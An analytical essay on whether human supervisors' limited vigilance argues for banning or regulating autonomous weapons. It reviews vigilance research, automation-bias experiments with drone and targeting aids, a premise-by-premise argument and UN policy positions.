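# Vigilance limits as an argument for banning or for regulating autonomous weapons

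## Autonomous weapons, human supervisors and vigilance

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further human intervention. Air-defence batteries that fire at incoming missiles and drones can work this way, as can protection systems on tanks and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a 2017 survey that found 49 such weapons. Most attack objects rather than people, and at the time of the report a person supervised almost all of them in real time.

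Real-time supervision means watching a weapon while it operates, with the ability and the time to intervene. The supervisor is supposed to catch the weapon's mistakes. But psychologists have found since the 1940s that people who watch for rare events miss more of them as the watch goes on, and a reliable weapon rarely makes mistakes. Governments, humanitarian organisations and scholars disagree about what follows from this.

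### Where the person stands

A battery of interceptor missiles might guard an airfield against drones. Its radar tracks whatever flies within range, its software sorts the tracks into hostile drones and everything else, and an operator sits at a screen. The crew can run this battery in several ways.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. The software marks a track as hostile, but the missile does not launch until the operator presses a key. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a watching person stops it. Once the software marks the track as hostile, a countdown starts, and the missile launches at zero if the operator has done nothing. In unsupervised operation, nobody can stop a launch, for example because the crew has switched the battery on and left, or because an enemy has jammed the link to the control post. The Congressional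 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, also calls this "human out of the loop", and US policy has its own labels for the other two arrangements.

The hardware may be identical in all of these cases, and the ICRC notes that a software upgrade alone could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. The cases differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an in-the-loop operator dozes off, the airfield is undefended, and the crew will soon find out. An on-the-loop battery keeps firing at whatever the software has marked, and as long as the software is right, nobody will notice that the operator is asleep.

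The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will attack, or exactly when and where. The battery's crew has chosen a type of target (hostile drones) and an area of sky. Only the operator can judge the individual target, and only during the countdown.

### What a veto takes

Suppose the software is right several hundred times in a row and then marks a medical helicopter as a hostile drone. To save the helicopter, the operator must complete four steps.

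1. **Notice.** Something about the track has to catch the operator's attention: its speed, its height, a missing or unexpected code.
2. **Understand.** The operator has to grasp that the object is probably a helicopter, that the battery has selected it, and that a launch is seconds away.
3. **Decide.** The operator has to conclude that this evidence outweighs the machine's classification, and that stopping is worth the risk of letting a real drone through.
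4. **Act.** The operator has to give the command to stop, and the command has to reach the weapon before impact.

The steps must all fit within the same limited time. Say the missile launches 12 seconds after the software marks the track and then flies for 8 seconds. An operator who takes 6 seconds to notice, 7 to understand, 4 to decide and 1 to press the key needs 18 seconds in all. If the crew can abort a missile in flight, the helicopter survives with 2 seconds to spare. Otherwise, the veto comes 6 seconds too late, even though the operator made no mistake. These figures are invented, but every on-the-loop weapon gives its operator a limited time to intervene.

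The chances of failure also accumulate across the steps. If an operator has a 90% chance of completing each of the four steps, given that they completed the earlier ones, they will complete the whole veto only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### Mackworth's clock

Research on vigilance began with a military failure in the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

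Mackworth built a laboratory stand-in for the radar. Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review for the US nuclear laboratory Sandia, describes a blank clock face on which a black pointer jumped 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the observer had to press a key. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the double jumps came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred jumps. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

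Detections dropped from the first half-hour to the second and then declined more slowly until the end of the two hours. Accounts of the experiment call the early drop sharp or drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a National Academies study of tank crews, puts it at about 10 percent. Most of Mackworth's observers therefore kept seeing the signals, but they quickly became measurably worse at a task that anyone could do perfectly for a minute. Many later experiments have found the same pattern, usually with the full decline occurring within 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it within the first 15. Psychologists call it the vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare signals, or a slowing of responses, as a watch goes on.

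Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in detection. A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another version of the experiment, observers waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but detections rose sharply once it came. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, credit the interruption rather than the encouragement, since Mackworth found that merely urging people to be attentive had no effect. In a further version, observers saw a second display on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone, with a warning to expect more signals while it was there. This had no effect either, which suggests that explaining the stakes to a battery operator may not keep them alert.

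How far the result applies to weapon crews is less certain than its fame suggests. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and complained that researchers had assumed the decrement more than they had established it. Most had given their subjects little practice and had not measured how visible the signal was to a fresh observer. Teichner found only a small loss for stationary signals and larger losses for moving ones, and attributed the larger losses to tired eyes. Results for complicated displays are also inconsistent. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which people watching three displays at once began to decline from the first signal, and others in which people watching between 6 and 36 sources for hours showed little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout.

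An experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, more closely resembled supervising the battery. Fifty-two people each watched a simulated air-traffic radar for two hours, with 16 targets always on the screen and 10 signals to detect in each half-hour. They became significantly slower to detect the signals as the session went on. In the invented time budget above, a veto in flight has only 2 seconds to spare, so taking three seconds longer to notice a problem would make it too late to save the helicopter, though a delay of a few seconds may do no harm in air-traffic monitoring.

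People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, regardless of the length of the watch. If a manufacturer halves the battery's error rate, the supervisor therefore becomes less likely to catch each remaining error. The total number of wrong launches may still fall, but the supervisor contributes less to preventing them.

### Seeing less, or reporting less

A person who stops pressing the key may have stopped seeing the signal, or may have become less willing to report it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two possibilities. It assumes that every event, signal or not, gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and the criterion is the amount of evidence the observer needs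 before responding.

Both can be worked out from the hit rate *H*, the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of ordinary events that the observer reports by mistake:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *d′* is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that early in the watch the battery operator stops 85 percent of wrong launches and 5 percent of correct ones. Two hours later the operator stops only 75 percent of the wrong ones. If needless stops have risen to 10 percent, the operator has become worse at telling helicopters from drones, because *d′* has dropped from about 2.7 to 2.0 while the criterion has not moved. If needless stops have fallen to about 2 percent, *d′* is still 2.7, and the operator just wants more proof before interfering.

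Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that the hit rate alone cannot show whether people have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion, because it is the same in both cases. The false-alarm rate does not always help either. In most vigilance experiments people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so the rate can barely fall, and a stricter criterion then looks just like lost sensitivity.

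Psychologists have argued for sixty years over whether vigilance declines because observers lose sensitivity or because they adopt a stricter criterion. By the 1970s the usual view was that the stricter criterion explained most of the decline. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. Critics later replied with the point about false alarms. In one experiment, which Klein and Feltmate recount, people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. The experimenters mixed in other animals as lures to provoke more false alarms. When they compared responses to only the targets and the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most recent studies find robust evidence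 only for a stricter criterion and for lapses, moments when the observer is not attending at all. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in every setting, and the evidence does not require doing so.

The outcome for the helicopter is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters for improving supervision. A clearer display helps an operator who cannot tell the tracks apart, but does much less for one who has learned, correctly, that the battery is almost never wrong. A stricter criterion may even be a reasonable response to experience, because people often start a watch expecting more signals than they get, and then adjust.

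### Other ways a veto fails

The vigilance decrement mainly makes operators less likely to notice a problem. To the extent that it comes from a stricter criterion for responding, it also affects their decisions, because an operator half-sees something odd and lets it pass. Several other failures can cause the same wrong launch.

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it has usually been right. Like long hours on watch, it makes operators miss things, but an operator who has seen 300 correct engagements may check the screen less often from the first minute of a shift. There is no reason to expect the half-hour break that revived Mackworth's observers to cure this.

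Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. The operator is looking, but decides poorly. For example, the operator sees that a track is too slow for a drone, but accepts the "hostile" label beside it. Automation bias can also affect an in-the-loop operator, who then approves a target that a careful look would have ruled out.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has lost it may notice an unusual track at once but not know whether the battery has already assigned a missile to it, or whether a friendly flight is due. Handing control back to such an operator can make matters worse. The ICRC gives the example of aircraft, where switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the current state of the flight.

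Lack of time is a different kind of problem, because even an alert, sceptical and well-informed operator fails if the missile arrives before they can intervene. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

Policy texts often treat these failures as a single problem with human supervision. The ICRC defines automation bias as "over-trust in the machine", which also covers complacency, and its list of problems with on-the-loop control has no separate entry for the vigilance decrement. The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may not fix another. Shorter watch periods address the vigilance decrement but not automation bias, and a longer countdown helps an operator who is short of time but not one who isn't monitoring the system.

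If the supervisor is unreliable, states could ban weapons that depend on such a supervisor. They could instead allow the weapons and set stricter requirements for their design and crew training. Or they could judge human control by what the commander knew and decided before switching the battery on, rather than by the person at the screen.

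## Experiments on people supervising drones and targeting aids

Watching Mackworth's clock is very unlike operating an air-defence battery, but later experiments have come closer to weapon supervision. In some, volunteers supervised simulated armed drones for hours with very little to do, which could show how attention holds up over a shift. Others mostly tested for automation bias by giving volunteers a few seconds to identify a target, followed by advice from a machine that was sometimes wrong.

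### Four hours with four drones

Operators of the Predator, an armed drone that the US Air Force used for surveillance and strikes, could spend shifts of up to 12 hours mostly watching and waiting. In MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, a former Predator squadron commander describes missions spent watching one suspected hiding place for weeks or months. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulator study of this kind of boredom. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis from the same MIT laboratory, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, although a few figures differ.

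Thirty people took part, three at a time, in a mock command centre. Each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The software planned the routes and followed any targets the vehicles found. The participant chose areas to search, labelled each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approved each missile launch, so the simulated weapon had a human in the loop. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, the software asked the participant to review a new plan. Each session had only four targets, two of them hostile. The required tasks took up about 2 percent of the time, but participants made extra work for themselves and were busy for 11 percent of it. They could also use phones, read books, eat snacks and talk to one another, and cameras recorded what they did.

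On average, participants gave the screen their full attention for 34 percent of the session. They watched it while doing something else, such as eating or stretching, for another 22 percent, and did not look at it for the remaining 44 percent. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention declined from the first hour to the third and then levelled off.

Hart calls this a decline in vigilance, but it differs somewhat from the vigilance decrement because Hart recorded where people looked, while Mackworth counted the signals they missed. Cummings and colleagues also report that reaction times to the software's prompts generally "decreased" over the four hours. If that means people answered faster, it is the opposite of the slowing that Mackworth's result would suggest.

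Inattention also did less harm than one would expect from those percentages. People who watched more closely tended to score better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The winner gave the screen her full attention for 75 percent of the session. The runner-up, who scored almost as well, spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant. During the argument he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour, often enough to help the software when required. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently, and note that four of their top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

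That strategy suits drones searching for slow-moving targets. It would work much less well for the battery, because 42 looks an hour is about one every 86 seconds, and the operator in the earlier example had 12 seconds between the software's decision and the launch.

Individual scores also varied widely around the average. Hart compared them with scores from an earlier, busier experiment on the same simulator, and found both the best and the worst results in the quiet sessions. Over a third of the participants in the quiet sessions destroyed every hostile target, while five people destroyed none in four hours. A perfect score was easier to get in these sessions because they had only two hostile targets, compared with five in the busier experiment. Participants who spent more time at the controls found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, because the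 software tracked better when people left it alone. Each extra percentage point of time at the controls was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points in tracking.

The same laboratory then tried to help people pay attention. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues put nine MIT students through two four-hour sessions on the simulator. In one session, chimes in their headphones reminded them to look at the screen, in a rhythm modelled on the runner-up's habits. The chimes made no significant difference to attention or scores, mainly because the students were distracted only 12 percent of the time. Some were confused about why the system kept prompting them when they were already watching. The most distracted student seemed to follow the rhythm of the chimes and scored above the average for that session, but this is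 a single case.

The gap between 44 percent and 12 percent is large for two groups doing nearly the same task. The nine students scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom and may simply have been unusual people. A military could try to select operators like them, although Cummings warns in the MIT News article that the conscientious people who do well at quiet monitoring might hesitate to fire.

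Neither experiment tested whether people would veto a mistaken attack, because the software sometimes scheduled the vehicles badly but never chose a wrong target and prepared to fire at it. The results show that many people stop watching a quiet system, some with little harm to their performance, but not how many would have saved the helicopter.

### Wrong advice about targets

An early experiment for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can change targets in flight, tested for automation bias. Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia had to choose which missile to redirect to a new target, using a printed table that listed the missiles, the targets and the time left to decide. Each student solved one problem with a computer's ranking of the three possible missiles and one without it. For half of the students, the computer-ranked problem included a piece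 of intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

The ranking made the students significantly faster and had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, but they made more mistakes when its first choice was wrong than when it was right. This fits automation bias. However, only the students with the wrong ranking had extra intelligence to absorb, which made their problem harder and may have caused some of their mistakes. In response to the result, the designers left recommendations out of their next prototype, which showed operators the available missiles and let them choose.

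People followed bad advice much more readily in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 people played a drone operator. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. Its disagreement was random, but the participants didn't know that. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

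When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how humanlike they were, most people also deferred to the robot, and they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

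Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI in life-or-death decisions. The participants were somewhat selective, though. The published figures imply that they gave up roughly 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. If they had changed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. It was also harder to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to, since those who at first thought they saw civilians changed their minds less often than those who thought they saw enemies.

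Participants had little besides the robot's opinion to guide them. The symbol was gone, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been correct, and their average confidence was only 55 out of 100. The robot said it could be wrong, but also that its programming equipped it to process imagery. An unsure person who defers to a second opinion in those conditions is not careless. The battery operator is in a better position because the screen still shows the helicopter's speed and height. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real military targeting. Their result is most relevant to targeting aids whose users cannot independently check a recommendation.

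### Cadets and the general public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of these experiments, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary, which they could check from the shape of its wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. Most then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

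They did so 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

These percentages count every change of answer, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so they are not error rates. The participants also did barely better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when flipping a coin would average 2.5. Taking advice is reasonable for someone who is guessing. The deference was not specific to machines, since people changed their answers most often for a thoroughly tested human analyst.

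A later experiment gives a reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently from the general public. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public by saying there was no such reason. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report running the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only AI advice in the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

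The cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, against 9.0 percent for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters said the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when they said it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

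Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Still, the cadets were volunteers (45 percent of those invited), and they took the test three years after the public did, when many people had more experience with AI.

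They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust of the machine far more common than excessive trust. That figure probably overstates the distrust, because it appears to count everyone who kept their answer when the advice was correct, including people whose answer already matched it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice. The reported percentage is out of 516, so it almost certainly includes the trials in which cadet and machine agreed.

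But people sometimes override machines that are correct. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe accidents of the opposite kind in 2003, when automation errors in the US Patriot air-defence system and crews' established practice of relying on its automatic settings contributed to three deaths. Telling crews to trust their machines less could therefore prevent some accidents and cause others.

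All of these people met their machine adviser for the first time during the test, whereas real crews work with the same equipment for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in command exercises for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. At the end, the cadets decided how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. They then received advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians.

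Thirty of the 62 changed their choice, 49 percent of those with a robot adviser and 48 percent of those with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so the result cannot show that anyone trusted the robot too much. The experiment also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some people may change their minds just because someone asks them again. But long acquaintance evidently did not make the cadets immune to the robot's influence, and the robot swayed them no more than a person did.

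### What the experiments measured

The table lists what each experiment can and cannot show about a supervisor's failures.

| Experiment | Length of task | What it measured | What it did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues; Hart | 4 hours | Attention over time; success at finding and destroying targets | Whether people stop a wrong attack |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues | Two sessions of 4 hours | The same, with and without reminders | Whether people stop a wrong attack |
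| Tomahawk retargeting | Two short decisions | Automation bias | Monitoring |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 12 short trials | Reliance on random advice | Monitoring; use of evidence that people can recheck |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 10 short trials | Changes of answer after advice | Monitoring; whether a change was a mistake |
| Kahn and colleagues | 10 short trials | Automation bias | Monitoring; failure to act without a prompt |
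| Tossell and colleagues | One dilemma after 3 months | Influence of advice on a moral choice | Monitoring; factual errors |

None of these experiments measured the vigilance decrement in the strict sense, and none put a person on the loop to stop a rare wrong attack.

Researchers use the same words for different failures, which makes the failures easy to confuse. Horowitz and Kahn adopt a definition of automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", and Kahn and colleagues add that it reduces active monitoring. Yet participants in both experiments had nothing to monitor, since they looked at one aircraft for a few seconds and then received advice about it. Citing these results as evidence that supervisors stop noticing a machine's errors confuses automation bias with the vigilance decrement. Mkrtchyan and colleagues blur a related distinction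 when they write that Hart's experiment confirmed vigilance as a predictor of performance, because Hart measured the share of time that people spent looking at the screen.

Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An in-the-loop operator who approves a strike on the helicopter makes an error of commission. An on-the-loop operator who lets the countdown run out makes an error of omission, usually without any warning that something is wrong. The experiments with advice tested only errors of commission, so they are more relevant to weapons that need a person's approval than to weapons that fire unless a person objects.

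Researchers also dispute whether results from laboratory volunteers apply to trained crews. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The experiments are good evidence that these failures can happen, but only weak evidence of how often they would in a working crew.

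## The argument from unreliable supervision, premise by premise

Evidence that supervisors miss a machine's mistakes does not show by itself that anyone should give up autonomous weapons. Getting from the psychology to a prohibition takes an argument with four premises:

1. Armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if a human can stop its wrongful attacks.
2. Real-time supervision is the means of stopping them.
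3. Supervisors often fail when the machine's errors are rare or fast.
4. Nobody can repair this failure well enough.

The conclusion is that armed forces must not use such weapons. A wrongful attack here is one against something the weapon's users had no right to attack, such as the medical helicopter that the battery misidentifies as a drone.

The conclusion follows only if two of the premises are read strictly. "Can stop" has to mean "can reliably stop", because otherwise a working abort button would be enough. Supervision also has to be the only way to prevent the attack, since a poor supervisor matters much less if something else can prevent it. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* describes Phalanx and C-RAM, defensive systems that fire unless a human aborts, as giving "the option—but not the guarantee" of meaningful human control, and premise 1 in its strict form requires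 the guarantee.

### Whether a human must be able to stop an attack

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the UN expert group on autonomous weapons to keep in its draft text the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini give a reason for such a requirement in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They want a person to act as a "fail-safe actor" who handles situations that engineered safeguards cannot.

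But the weapon might do better without human supervision. Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that if it does, safety can hardly be the reason for keeping a human involved. Davidovic's examples include ship defences that must react faster than people can and drone swarms that share too much information for an operator to interpret.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that performing better on average does not mean performing better every time. Machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Image-recognition software has taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes a person would easily have noticed. A machine that outperforms a human on average might therefore still do better with a human supervising it, and the law of armed conflict requires all feasible precautions.

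This is a good reason to keep a supervisor who does little harm. An operator who can only veto launches cannot cause additional wrongful ones, and does harm only by stopping correct ones. The same point is a weaker reason to forbid a weapon that has no supervisor, because armies use many weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives the examples of anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and a grenade thrown into a building. A defender of premise 1 has to explain why autonomous weapons need a safeguard that artillery does not. The best available explanation is that the users of an autonomous weapon do not choose its individual targets.

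### Whether stopping an attack requires watching it

Wood thinks people can control a weapon by limiting what it can attack. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also require several sensors to agree on a target, upload a list of markings that the weapon must not attack, and program it to switch off after an hour. Nobody watches the weapon, but it seldom comes across a bulldozer. Wood accepts that it may still hit one, as soldiers using any weapon may hit civilians.

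Davidovic describes a similar form of control on warships. The Aegis combat system can search for, track and engage over 100 targets at once. The commander does not decide every shot, but chooses in advance how much autonomy the system has against each type of threat. Wood argues that requiring direct control over individual attacks would rule out many missile defences that few people object to, and calls such demands "bans in disguise".

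Several governments also reject premise 2. An automatic United Nations (2026) transcript of the expert group's latest session records Singapore's objection to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said that threats in air defence arrive in seconds and a human could not intervene meaningfully. The slowness of supervisors is the core of premise 3, but Singapore used it to argue for dropping the supervision requirement, not the weapon. Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgment through design, operating limits and mission planning. The ICRC's delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in each specific attack.

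Limits set before launch depend on information that may go out of date. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept planning-stage control for targets that commanders have already located, but not for weapons that search for targets. The Israeli Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, during which the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. At the UN session, Norway's delegate said that the legal duty of constant care requires reassessment when circumstances change, so a decision made before activation will not always be enough. Pakistan's delegate added a distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is the ability to act. Under that distinction, a commander could be fully diligent and still be using a weapon that nobody can stop.

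How long the weapon operates and how much can change in that time should decide most of these cases. Wood's limits may provide nearly all the control needed if the crew switches the battery on for ten minutes over closed airspace, but they may not over nine hours. Even the Harpy example does not prove premise 2, though. Calling off a Harpy when a radar moves requires a working link and someone who learns that the radar has moved, and neither Norway nor Pakistan asked for constant direct control. Norway also wanted to limit how many attacks a weapon could make before a person had to authorise more.

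### Whether supervisors fail often enough

Experiments on drone supervision and targeting advice support premise 3, but they do not give a failure rate for working crews. There is also some evidence against the premise. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed results in research on human oversight, including cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors.

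Failures in real work make it harder to dismiss the premise as a laboratory effect. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had the final decision to fire, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Requiring a person to approve each launch is therefore no sure remedy. Professional screeners also miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, radiologists have missed as many as 30 percent of them and airport baggage screeners as many as 95 percent.

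Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) help explain such misses in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

However, results from screening do not transfer directly to weapons. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use signals that soon disappear, while a radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary. The battery operator's situation is in between, because the helicopter's track stays on the screen, but only until the countdown ends.

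The premise is on firmer ground when errors are fast, because even an alert operator may have too little time.

### Whether anyone can repair the failure

Researchers have found ways to make people better at catching rare errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written software, recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the machine's and keep practising without it, and that managers plant errors for them to find. Planted targets reduced misses in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, as did motivation and false feedback in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

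These remedies have limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also made people report more targets that were not there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets were no better than a second screener. Planted targets may still help, since a second screener may be a remedy too.

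Davidovic raises the more awkward problem that good test results may partly reflect the operators' agreement with the machine. Suppose that during tests of a targeting aid, operators distrust correct advice whenever the target is next to something that resembles a school bus. The engineers remove the misleading detail from the display, the operators start to agree with the machine, and the test scores improve. If the object later really is a school bus, the operators can no longer see the detail that would have made them hesitate.

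Improving supervisors' attention also doesn't give them more time to decide. A longer countdown does, but it lets real drones come closer. Whether a more attentive supervisor is good enough depends on how many errors the machine makes and how harmful a needless veto is, neither of which is in premise 4.

### Which premise each policy rejects

The three main policy conclusions differ in which premises they accept.

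| Policy | Premise rejected | What supporters have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the weapons | None | No design or training makes supervision good enough, and nothing can replace it |
| Require better design and training | 4 | Supervisors catch enough errors once the improvements are in place |
| Judge control by other means | 2 | Limits set before launch, or similar measures, prevent enough wrongful attacks |

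People who reject premise 2 can accept everything psychologists have found about vigilance. They can even agree that supervision is beyond repair, because that is a reason to rely on something else. More experiments showing that supervisors fail therefore cannot settle their dispute with supporters of a ban. Experiments on remedies could settle the dispute between supporters of a ban and supporters of better design, if the two sides first agreed on what counts as good enough.

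One can also reject premise 1 and allow an unsupervised weapon wherever it does at least as well without a human. Someone who rejects premise 3 can leave existing supervision as it is.

Real proposals don't fit the table neatly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks for a prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, which leaves open how a system might have it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft, combines several approaches, including limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, and it tells states to reduce automation bias as much as possible. It also lists timely deactivation "and/or" self-disabling mechanisms, so a state could follow that item without anyone watching the weapon. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey put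 on record at the session's close that the final report should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

Governments have not yet chosen between these policies. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

### Counting the wrongful attacks that remain

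A simple formula shows how the supervisor and the machine together determine the number of wrongful attacks:

wrongful attacks remaining = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d* × *t*)

*N* is the number of attacks the weapon starts, and *e* is the share of them that are errors. *d* is the chance that the supervisor notices that an attack is an error, and is not the sensitivity *d′* of signal detection theory. *t* is the chance that the supervisor then acts in time. Multiplying *d* by *t* gives the share of errors that the supervisor stops.

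Suppose the battery starts 1,000 attacks and 1 percent of them, or 10, are errors. If the supervisor notices 60 percent of the errors and acts in time on 80 percent of those, the supervisor stops 48 percent of them, and 5.2 wrongful attacks remain. The table varies these invented figures.

| Case (1,000 attacks) | *e* | *d* | *t* | Errors | Wrongful attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 5.2 |
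| Less time to act | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Always enough time | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Much better machine | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Much better machine, less attentive supervisor | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Slightly better machine, less attentive supervisor | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9 | 5.4 |

Extra time helps only with errors that the supervisor has noticed, so four wrongful attacks remain even if the supervisor always has enough.

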